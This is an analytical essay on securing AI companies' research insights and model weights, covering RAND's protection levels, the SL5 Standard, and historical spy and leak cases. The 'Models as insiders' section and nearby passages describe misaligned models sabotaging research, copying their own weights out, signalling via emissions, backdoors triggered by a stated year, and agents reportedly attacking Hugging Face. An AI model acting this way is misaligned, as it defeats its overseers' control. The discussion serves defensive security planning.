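The evidence from AI companies consists of a few cases in which internal warnings seem to have failed. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to the lawmakers' letter that Constantin describes, which cites The New York Times. That exchange and earlier staff warnings about OpenAI's security are now public, but successful channels are much less visible because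 a concern that a manager resolves rarely becomes news.

SB 53 now requires large AI developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries for the company's directors. An employee who hears every month that someone is working on the problem may be more willing to wait before disclosing it outside the company. But the law doesn't require companies to publish how many reports they receive or resolve, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the channels work.

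## Two designs for stronger protection: RAND's levels for research ideas and the SL5 Standard

Most of the companies in these cases had access controls, but the material leaked through trusted people or unguarded places. Two groups published designs for stronger protection in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for the top level of RAND's original scale, mostly to protect model weights.

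### Forty-four routes to an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which someone could obtain an insight without permission, 38 of them taken from RAND's 2024 catalogue for weights. The six new ones are mainly ways to steal an idea rather than a large file. A spy can photograph a whiteboard through a window, hide a microphone in a meeting room or read over a researcher's shoulder on a train. He can question a former employee, or draw information out of a current one without her realising that he is collecting it, which intelligence officers call elicitation. An attacker could also poison a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less protected place when a certain phrase appears in its input.

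Hidden microphones have gone undetected for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not find the device until 1952.

The experts RAND consulted worried most about routes that work through people. AI researchers enjoy talking about technical work, and at a conference dinner they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Former employees may not realise that some of what they know is proprietary. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, wrongly set permissions and staff who fall for tricks. These routes need little skill because they depend on the defender's mistakes.

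This evidence comes from 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. For each route, the experts judged, yes or no, whether attackers of a given class could manage it and whether defences could reduce the risk. The RAND team combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the scores for attackers and defences to find where a draft level was too weak or too strong.

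Scores like these measure how many experts consider a route feasible more than how dangerous it is. A route that all 20 experts think is just barely feasible scores as high as one they all consider easy. With so few experts, the margin of error is also large. If 14 of the 20 call a route feasible, it is about 20 percentage points either way, even for a random sample, and RAND did not choose its experts at random. Three specialised in spying through people, and only one in AI research. Their ratings are a good guide to what a security team should think about, but they can't show how often anyone uses a route or how many attempts a defence would stop.

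Professional background also affected the answers. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks that never became public. They may also be used to employers for whom cost matters less.

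### Five levels of protection for insights

Each level matches one of RAND's classes of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The table lists some of the main things each level adds.

| Level | Staff | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements | Monitoring software on important devices, alarms for network intrusions |
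| 2 | Security training, a fixed procedure for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Encrypted devices, permissions by role, sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Background screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour, spot checks | Sensitivity labels, formal compartments with codewords, no USB drives or personal devices |
| 4 | Approval for foreign travel, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, searches on the way out | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two people to open the most sensitive material, isolated networks, shielded and soundproof rooms |
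| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, travel bans, possibly housing on site | Physically isolated facilities, handover of data by hand, separate suppliers for each compartment |

At Level 3, a company starts to plan for dishonest employees. It labels each document by the harm its disclosure would do, and the label determines where people may store the document and which programs may open it. The insider-threat programme includes software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags changes, such as a sudden rise in downloads. Level 3 also limits copying and pasting into applications the company doesn't manage. That rule might have stopped Ding, who pasted Google's documents into a notes application, unless Google had approved the application for confidential text.

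At level 4, the operating system tags copies and other files made from a secret document and blocks them from being saved in unapproved places. The company also gives people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one setting changed, so that a leaked version can be traced to the person or group that had it. Employees must take holidays, during which a colleague takes over their work and may notice something wrong.

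Some level 4 measures that look excessive guard against demonstrated attacks. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed a bag of crisps with a high-speed camera and recovered intelligible speech from its vibrations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend playing masking noise at the windows of sensitive buildings.

Staff surveillance at this level combines door records, travel, unusual meetings and the contents of messages, so it could reveal that an employee has contacted a lawyer or regulator. A company that wants its staff to use the legal routes for raising concerns would need to strictly limit who sees the results.

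### One training recipe under each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power than its competitors need. The training team knows the recipe. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, because her team must decide what to collect next.

Without any protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1 the recipe is in a central repository and the company logs who opens it, but any employee can read it, and so can a thief who steals any employee's password.

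At level 2, only the training team and people with an explicit need can open the repository. Chen asks her manager, who passes the request to the head of the training team. He sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. No technical control prevents him from sending the full recipe, so the protection depends on his judgement.

At level 3, the training team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and Chen's has SUMMIT. Members of each compartment sign a separate confidentiality agreement. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary without the recipe's techniques or settings and sends it to SUMMIT through a channel the company monitors. Because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before, the system raises an alert.

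Level 4 requires two ALPINE members to approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a mark that identifies it as hers, and the system applies the same export restrictions to anything she writes based on it. ALPINE's files have their own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read them.

At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, and its members may not discuss their work outside their building. She sends her question through administrators who are not cleared to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive.

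The scheme greatly reduces what an attacker learns by compromising Chen, though it works less well for very short insights. If the secret is that one unusual kind of data makes training twice as efficient, a useful summary has to reveal it to her. The ALPINE team also knows the whole recipe at every level. Splitting the recipe among several teams would protect it from any single member, but then nobody could see how to improve it as a whole.

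Each question also takes longer. Suppose Chen needs five rounds of questions before she can decide. If a round takes an hour at level 1 and two days at level 5, her decision takes ten working days instead of one. She might stop asking and guess, which would leave the company with worse data. Compartments are also hard to apply to senior managers, since someone has to know enough about several compartments to divide money and computing power among them.

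### What the SL5 Standard requires for weights

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from leading AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The standard is meant to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The published text, version 0.1, covers only the requirements that take years to prepare for.

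The standard assumes RAND's strongest attacker, a top-priority state operation. It is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would increasingly earn its money from what its models discover internally rather than from selling access to them. That matters because the protected network has no internet connection, so outside customers couldn't use a model running there, and the company would have to serve them with other models.

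The weights are in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated areas within that network. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network cable may link one enclave directly to another. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed may run inside, so researchers can't work there by trial and error, as many usually do. If engineers need to move more data than the outgoing limit allows, they carry it on encrypted drives. These restrictions may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues list this among their most important open questions.

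A hardware limit on outgoing data is the last defence. Unlike a software limit, it should still hold if an attacker has taken over every computer in the enclave undetected. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open because it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the company expects.

The difficulty with limiting outgoing data is leaving enough room for work. For the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least five years, even if the thief compresses it tenfold, a company can let out only about 110 megabytes a day. That is roughly 27 million tokens of plain text at four bytes each. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million a day, so the limit allows six agents to work around the clock. If nine-tenths of their output is private reasoning that can stay inside, it allows about 63.

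A company that wants AI to do its research would presumably want thousands of agents. It could compress the text or, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, let the protected model send out only brief plans for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. But a brief plan for a promising experiment is itself an algorithmic insight, and the limit doesn't protect it. Once the plan leaves the enclave, its secrecy depends on the wider isolated network, the buildings and the staff.

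Those buildings follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. However, the company's own security chief certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much that is worth compared with a government inspection. The company also decides which models are dangerous enough to need this protection.

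### Vetting without a government

The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary access to company systems up to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one American officials complete for a security clearance. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know her. It screens everyone again every 13 to 18 months, with the most sensitive jobs screened most often.

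From the third level, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also tell the company when they travel. Custodians also accept restrictions that apply after they leave, though any that prevent them from working for a competitor may be hard to enforce in California. Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. At least one custodian must help approve any operation on the weights.

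A company can't check people as thoroughly as a government can, because it may use only sources lawfully open to a private employer. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of clearance, but doubt that it is enough against a top state operation. A foreign agency that has prepared a candidate for years will presumably have prepared her references too. The two-person rule partly makes up for weak vetting.

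Privacy law could weaken the scheme further. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether companies can carry out the monitoring in states with strict rules, such as California and Illinois. They also have not settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

### Models as insiders

Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, as a kind of insider. Like an employee, it works inside the company's defences and has permission to use sensitive systems. It might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes it reasonable to plan for models that break out of their limits, though no model is known to have stolen its own weights.

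Many defences against spies would also hinder such a model. The limit on outgoing data applies no matter who is sending it, and a model on a network with no outside connection can't send its weights out. Thiergart and colleagues also consider whether an advanced model could signal to the outside by varying its computer's electromagnetic emissions, and they require shielded racks in the enclaves.

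Defences that depend on human motives don't carry over to AI models. Models can't be vetted through interviews with old friends, and the threat of prison or of losing shares presumably doesn't deter them. Two-person approval also fails if both approvers rely on the same model's advice. Confinement is a poor defence against sabotage, because a model can write subtly faulty code without sending anything out. The draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models yet, but Thiergart and colleagues expect to address the threat more directly in later versions.

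A model can also act as an insider for an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An attacker who poisoned a company's training data in this way could get help from inside without recruiting an employee.

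### Keeping the weights inside the chip

In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI chip, and someone who controls that processor may be able to read the weights as they pass through. The standard requires the AI chip to receive the weights encrypted, decrypt them internally with a key that the rest of the server can't read, and encrypt all data again before it leaves the chip. A key built into the chip at the factory lets it prove that it is genuine and runs approved software before anyone sends it the weights.

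This would stop many insiders who pass other checks. An administrator with full control of the server, or a technician who walks off with a disk, would get only scrambled data. It would also help prevent cloud companies' staff from extracting Claude's weights from machines in their own data centres, provided the chip resists physical attack. It wouldn't stop someone who can get malicious code signed.

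In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security. The respondents ranked this kind of protected computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations. The ranking shows what the respondents would like to have, not what manufacturers can supply.

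Current chips don't provide enough protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to keep their memory isolated, and the security guarantees of commercial chips don't cover physical attacks. Current designs also can't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a forbidden one. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, removes the need to trust the main processor, but a company can't add such features to chips it already owns, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to include them before the design is final.

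### Costs, recruitment and waiting time

RAND's experts largely agreed that levels 4 and 5 would slow research, and those who stressed this damage did not generally deny the threat. They disagreed about whether the extra security was worth the slower research, which depends on how valuable a particular insight is.

The largest drawback may be that recruiting becomes harder. Researchers who can choose between several well-paid jobs would have to accept searches, reports on their relationships and the need for permission to travel abroad. At level 5, they might also have to live next to the laboratory. Level 5 also limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, so an American company that applied the rule could lose some of its best foreign researchers to a competitor with looser rules. Applying level 5 only to a small project would limit this loss.

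Companies also need government help for part of the design. Better vetting might require classified contracts or new laws, and only governments and their contractors can get the strongest American network encryption devices. Accepting this help would give a government more influence over the company, perhaps including whom it hires.

Much of the work has to start before anyone knows whether it will be necessary, because secure buildings, chips and vetting programmes take years. Thiergart and colleagues aim to have the protection ready in 2028 or 2029, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A company that starts now and meets the schedule could therefore still have a dangerous model before the protection is ready.

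### Estimates of where companies stand

No company has published an independent test of its defences against RAND's levels, so outsiders can only estimate which levels companies meet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the measures for levels 1 and 2, though in the story of Dr Chen they call level 1 "current best practice". They consider level 3 achievable without changing a company beyond recognition, since defence contractors and other regulated businesses already work that way.

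OpenAI's shared code repository resembles level 1, while its restricted projects resemble level 2 or 3. Google had logs and monitoring software that belong to level 3, but if Ding's lawyers were right, its controls on access to documents were closer to level 1. Leading companies probably protect most of their insights at level 1 or 2 and a few projects at level 3.

They probably protect weights better. One developer has promised security roughly at SL2, and Anthropic's controls go further in several respects, although its ASL-3 standard fell short of SL3 on protection against insiders. The best-defended companies seem to be at SL2 to SL3, but this estimate could easily be wrong by a level, since companies don't publish their weaknesses. SL5 is almost certainly out of reach for now, because the chips it requires are not on sale.

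### Can any design hold against a state for years?

A sceptic can argue that even SL5 is hopeless against a state that makes theft a top priority, because the state can try for years and needs to succeed only once, while the company has to guard every employee, supplier and cable the whole time. Some of RAND's experts took this view in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is limited and that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned data made by a skilled attacker. Gekker and colleagues write that no company can handle state threats alone.

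Even a powerful state has limited resources. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company that can defeat the standard operations forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations, which the state may prefer to use elsewhere. Compartments make the state's task harder still, because a spy in SUMMIT learns almost nothing about ALPINE and the state has to start again there. The defence also needs to last only as long as the secret is valuable.

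This reply works well for an ordinary model or training trick. It is much weaker for the models that SL5 is meant to protect, because a state would mount a top-priority operation to get an AI that can do its own research.

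## Government secrets: what clearances and compartmentalisation achieved over decades

Governments can protect secrets in ways that no AI company can. They can investigate staff for months, put armed guards on buildings and imprison leakers for decades. Security specialists have proposed milder versions of these controls for AI companies. The American and British record since the 1940s is the best evidence of what the full versions achieve.

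### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Its head, General Leslie Groves, relied on compartmentalisation, and most workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee learned what they had been making only after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

Groves made an exception to compartmentalisation at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted his scientists to hear about each other's problems, and Groves reluctantly accepted a regular meeting where they could discuss the whole project. This probably sped up the design, but it also let a spy among the scientists learn about work far outside his own.

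Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 as part of the British delegation. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he later confessed to giving the Soviet Union secrets about the design of the weapons developed there. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* recounts that Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, sent the Soviets vital secrets before Fuchs did. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that scientists like Fuchs did not act for money. Some may simply have been communists, while others may have wanted to keep one country from having a monopoly on the bomb.

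American codebreakers exposed these men by deciphering wartime Soviet cables in a secret project called Venona. Vetting and the guards at Los Alamos had not caught the men. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* describes a message from the Soviet mission in New York that named Fuchs as a source. British officials questioned him in December 1949, and he confessed within weeks. By then he had been spying for more than eight years, starting in Britain in 1941. He served nine years of a 14-year sentence.

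The cables also implicated Hall, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. He admitted nothing, and prosecutors could not use the cables in court without revealing that American codebreakers had read them. Pruitt explains on the History Channel's website that the public learned about him only in the mid-1990s, when the government released the decrypts. She also writes that the authorities did not want to charge Clarence Hiskey, a chemist, because a trial would have exposed his secret wartime work. Secrecy about Venona therefore protected Hall from prosecution, even though Soviet intelligence had learned of the project from its own agents in the late 1940s.

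The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about 49 months after the first American test. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who worked on that bomb, said the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). He noted that Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. Flerov had a reason to play down the spies' contribution, but other estimates are similar. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that all the atomic spies together saved about two years, and the historian David Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them.

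If the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the American monopoly on the bomb would have lasted 61 to 73 months without them, so the leaks shortened it by between a fifth and a third. This was a serious loss, but much smaller than one might expect from a leak of the bomb's design, partly because the Soviet Union was also short of uranium, which documents could not supply.

Groves's controls worked better against Germany, which seems to have learned nothing useful about the project before surrendering. But secrecy can itself reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

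### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency had all passed background checks and had access to highly classified information.

| Spy | Period of spying | Apparent motive | What exposed the spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | April 1985 to February 1994 | Money | A search among people with access to lost cases, followed by a study of his bank deposits |
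| Hanssen | 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001 | Money, excitement and a wish to feel superior | Information from a Russian source |
| Montes | Late 1984 to September 2001 | Opposition to American policy in Latin America | An old suspicion that matched an FBI search for a Cuban spy |

Ames told the KGB about nearly every Soviet agent he knew of. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General says his information led to the execution of at least ten CIA and FBI sources. He earned less than $70,000 a year but paid cash for a $540,000 house and a new Jaguar, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The report includes a CIA memo about his unexplained wealth, written in December 1990, more than three years before his arrest. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994) added that he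 was often drunk at work and failed to file required reports on his professional activities.

Hanssen spied for about nine of the 21 years between his first approach to the Soviets and his arrest. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the most detailed public account. Early in his career, Hanssen spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage cases, although he was working on ordinary crime at the time. Later he ran thousands of searches on the FBI's case computer, including searches for his own name and address to check whether the FBI suspected him. The system logged these searches, but the FBI checked the logs only after someone alleged wrongdoing.

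People did notice warning signs. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor he had heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the concern. Years later, FBI computer specialists discovered that Hanssen had tried to install a password-cracking program. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and the FBI took no action against him.

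Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It found no conclusive evidence, but the investigators were so sure of their theory that they sent the Justice Department a 70-page report asking whether it could prosecute him. The FBI identified Hanssen only in late 2000, after reportedly paying a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for the KGB's file on its anonymous American spy. The file included a recording of the spy's voice.

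Montes was harder to catch because she took no salary from Cuba and removed hardly anything from her office. The FBI says she memorised documents at work and typed up the details at home. Neither data-loss prevention software nor a bag search would have detected this.

In 1996 a colleague told DIA security that he suspected Montes of being under Cuban influence. A security officer interviewed her and found too little to justify an investigation. In 2000 the officer heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, remembered the interview and contacted the bureau. The Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) quoted a counterintelligence official as saying that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky", and found that agencies' reluctance to share what they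 knew had let her continue spying for years.

Polygraphs, or lie detector tests, did little good. Ames passed several, Montes passed one, and the FBI never tested Hanssen. After Ames's arrest, FBI security managers asked for random tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared accusing innocent people. Hanssen said later that detailed financial disclosure would have deterred him most. Disclosure might also have exposed Ames, but it would not have exposed Montes, who had no secret income.

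Compartmentalisation can help investigators find a spy as well as limit what he learns, because it gives them a list of people who could have leaked a secret. The joint CIA and FBI unit that investigated the losses of the 1980s could narrow its search to 40 CIA employees, including Ames. The FBI had tried something similar in 1986, after learning that the Soviets had arrested its two best KGB sources, whom Ames and Hanssen had each betrayed, four months apart. It gave up because its records were so poor, and so many people had seen the files without needing to, that it could not work out who had known about the two men.

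The Justice Department's inspector general made 21 recommendations after the Hanssen case, but in 2003 he found the FBI's case computer system still insecure. The FBI had decided against improving it because a replacement was due that December, but abandoned the replacement in 2005.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found "mixed progress" and cited the case of Leandro Aragoncillo, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst, had sent dozens of classified documents to opposition leaders in the Philippines. His colleagues had raised concerns, but supervisors were slow to act, and the FBI investigated seriously only after another agency alerted it.

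### What the statistics say about spies

In 1985 the United States learned that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been spying for the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years. The Defense Department responded by setting up a research centre on personnel security, which has kept a database of American spies ever since. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) uses the database to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015, grouped by when they began.

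| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Active for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Active for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Active for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money as the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause as the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
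| Disgruntlement as the only or main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |

The authorities often caught spies before they did any damage, but 155 of the 209 passed information. Three-quarters of those 155 continued for at least a year, and more than a third for at least five.

Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening. Part of the fall may not be real, because someone who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the database leaves out anyone who started in 2000 but had not attracted suspicion. Several spies from earlier periods were discovered only after the study's previous edition in 2008.

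About 58 per cent of the people whose recruitment is known volunteered, often by contacting a foreign embassy. Training staff to recognise foreign recruiters therefore does not address the majority, who look for a buyer themselves. Few of them got rich, and among people who began after 1989 and whose payments are known, 68 per cent received nothing. Across all three groups, the authorities caught about half of the unpaid before they could pass anything, and another quarter did not seek payment because they acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country or cause.

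Tips and surveillance accounted for about three-fifths of the detections whose method is known. Surveillance usually requires a suspect, so tips are probably even more important than this figure suggests. But agencies often hide how they caught someone, so published explanations may be incomplete or deliberately misleading.

The motives are uncertain as well, because researchers inferred them from press reports, court papers and books, and spies tend to describe their reasons in a flattering way after their arrest. The sample also includes some people who had no clearance and others who broke export laws or stole trade secrets for foreign governments.

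These crimes are rare among vetted staff. The 67 people in the latest group began spying over a 26-year period, or about 2.6 a year, while millions of Americans held clearances. That is roughly one known case a year for every million cleared people, even if all 67 had clearances. Vetting may be part of the reason, but most people would probably never spy anyway, and there is no comparable group of people who were given clearances without vetting. The rate also leaves out undetected spies and most leaks to journalists, which the government rarely prosecuted before 2009.

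### Four leaks and the reforms between them

Between 2010 and 2023, four insiders copied large amounts of classified material, and all of it reached the internet or the press. Each leak led to official inquiries or new rules, so the later leaks show which lessons the agencies had applied.

| Leaker | Material | Time from first known copying or leak to discovery | What led to discovery | What supervisors or colleagues had seen |
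|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst, 2010 | More than 700,000 military and diplomatic documents | About four months | She confided in a hacker, who told the authorities | Outbursts at work and signs of distress |
| Edward Snowden, contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), 2013 | An estimated 1.5 million documents, according to a congressional committee | About 11 months | Newspapers published some of them | Disputes with managers |
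| Joshua Schulte, CIA programmer, 2016 | Much of the CIA's collection of hacking tools | About 10½ months | WikiLeaks published them | A feud with a colleague, and the restoration of computer privileges that managers had removed |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard technician, 2022–23 | Hundreds of intelligence documents, many about the war in Ukraine | About 14 months | Copies spread from a private chat group and reached the press | Note-taking from secret reports, and searches unrelated to his job |

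Manning could read the diplomatic cables because the government had deliberately widened access to them. After the attacks of September 2001, the official commission criticised agencies for guarding information too closely and urged them to share more. The Defense Department Office of the Inspector General quoted that advice in its report on Montes and agreed that better sharing would have helped to catch her. Five years after that report, Manning, an analyst in Iraq, could download correspondence from American embassies around the world and copy it onto a disc she had labelled as music.

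The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Investigators looking for a Cuban spy needed to share their clues with a few people at other agencies, not with every analyst on the military network. But the government opened whole databases, which is much easier than deciding who needs each file.

The government then restricted copying to discs and drives on most military computers that handled secrets. In October 2011 President Obama ordered all agencies with classified networks to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. Snowden began his large-scale copying less than a year later. The NSA had software for spotting unusual behaviour but had reportedly not installed the latest version at his Hawaii site because the network there was too slow. As a systems administrator, he also had a legitimate reason to move files in bulk and was exempt from some limits on ordinary users.

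After Snowden's leak, the NSA announced that it would require two people to be present for certain administrative work and would cut the number of administrators. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges or fully introduced the technology for monitoring them. That August, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking secret material home for about 20 years. He continued for three years after Snowden's leak, while the agency was improving its defences against insiders.

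Schulte's department at the CIA had even weaker controls. An internal CIA task force reported in October 2017 that staff shared administrators' passwords, and that the department had no effective limits on removable drives and had not compartmentalised most of its hacking tools. The department also did not monitor what individual users did on its network. These were among the main gaps the government had set out to close after Manning and Snowden, but the department had prioritised building new tools.

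The CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the files, 321 days after Schulte copied them. The task force wrote that if he had secretly given them to a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The four leakers went undetected for months, while Ames, Hanssen and Montes went undetected for years, probably because the leaks became public and a foreign intelligence service keeps quiet about a good source. The agencies had not become much better at detection.

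By the time of Teixeira's leak, failure to act on warnings did more damage than missing software. Supervisors knew by September 2022 that he had taken notes from classified material. They told him to stop, and in October ordered him to stop looking deeply into intelligence he did not need. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading such intelligence again. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that some members of his unit had deliberately kept what they knew from security officials, and that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

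He maintained the computers, but his unit encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. In a secret workplace, this practice blurred the distinction between what he could open and what he needed to read, though it is good management in most others. He also worked night shifts with little supervision, and nobody checked what he printed.

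Three of the four leakers had special access because they built or maintained computer systems. Need-to-know rules are hard to apply to such people, because a technician may have to open any folder to repair it even if he has no reason to read the contents. Two-party authorisation suits this work better, but it is expensive at night and at small sites.

The reforms may still have prevented other leaks. An analyst who tried Manning's method in 2015 would have found it harder to copy files to a disc, and no inquiry would have recorded the attempt if she gave up. But each organisation mostly improved the systems that had just failed, and the next leaker worked somewhere else. Long prison sentences did not stop these leakers either. A court gave Manning 35 years in 2013, although President Obama later commuted most of it. Schulte copied the CIA's tools three years after that sentence. He eventually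 got 40 years for the leak and other crimes, and Teixeira got 15 years.

### Secrets that lasted

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages encrypted on the Enigma machine. Roughly 10,000 people worked on this at its height, yet the British public learned little about it until Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book about it in 1974. Germany investigated the security of Enigma several times during the war and kept using it.

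John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union. The operation survived the leak because the Soviets were also fighting Germany and had no reason to warn it. The secret lasted as long as it needed to, since Germany did not learn before the end of the war that its messages were being read.

Compartmentalisation helped because most staff saw only their own small part of the process. Special officers also delivered the intelligence to commanders and made sure the messages were destroyed or returned. Before attacking a supply convoy they had found through decrypted messages, the Allies often sent a plane over it so that the enemy would think the pilot had spotted the ships. Access controls cannot give this protection, because people's actions can reveal a secret even when they use it properly.

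British intelligence also kept a purely mathematical secret. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, showed that two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. The technique, now called public-key cryptography, protects much of the traffic on the internet. GCHQ kept the work secret for 27 years, until December 1997.

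But the secret had lost most of its value long before then. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the idea in 1976, and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced essentially the same method as Cocks's. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and four on the method, but it had made little use of either, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

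A private company kept a similar secret from outside researchers for longer. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard worked out a powerful attack on such ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew the technique and asked them not to publish it. Outside researchers rediscovered and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it since 1974. The technique stayed secret for about 15 years without company-wide clearances, because few people knew it and they could build a resistant cipher without explaining why it was resistant.

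These secrets had little in common technically, but the people who knew them had few reasons to reveal them. Most of Bletchley Park's staff believed in the war, and no competitor was offering them or GCHQ's mathematicians several times their salary for what they knew. Few people knew the two mathematical secrets, which also helped. Bletchley Park shows that a large organisation can keep a secret from its main enemy for a few years, at least when almost everyone agrees on who that enemy is.

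Outside competition mattered more for the mathematical secrets. In 1970 very few people outside governments studied cryptography seriously. Once universities and companies took up the subject, they rediscovered what GCHQ knew within a few years. AI companies are in a worse position, because thousands of capable researchers elsewhere are already working on the same problems. A company could match GCHQ's security and still lose its lead to researchers who had never seen its documents.

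### Undetected leaks and secrets still kept

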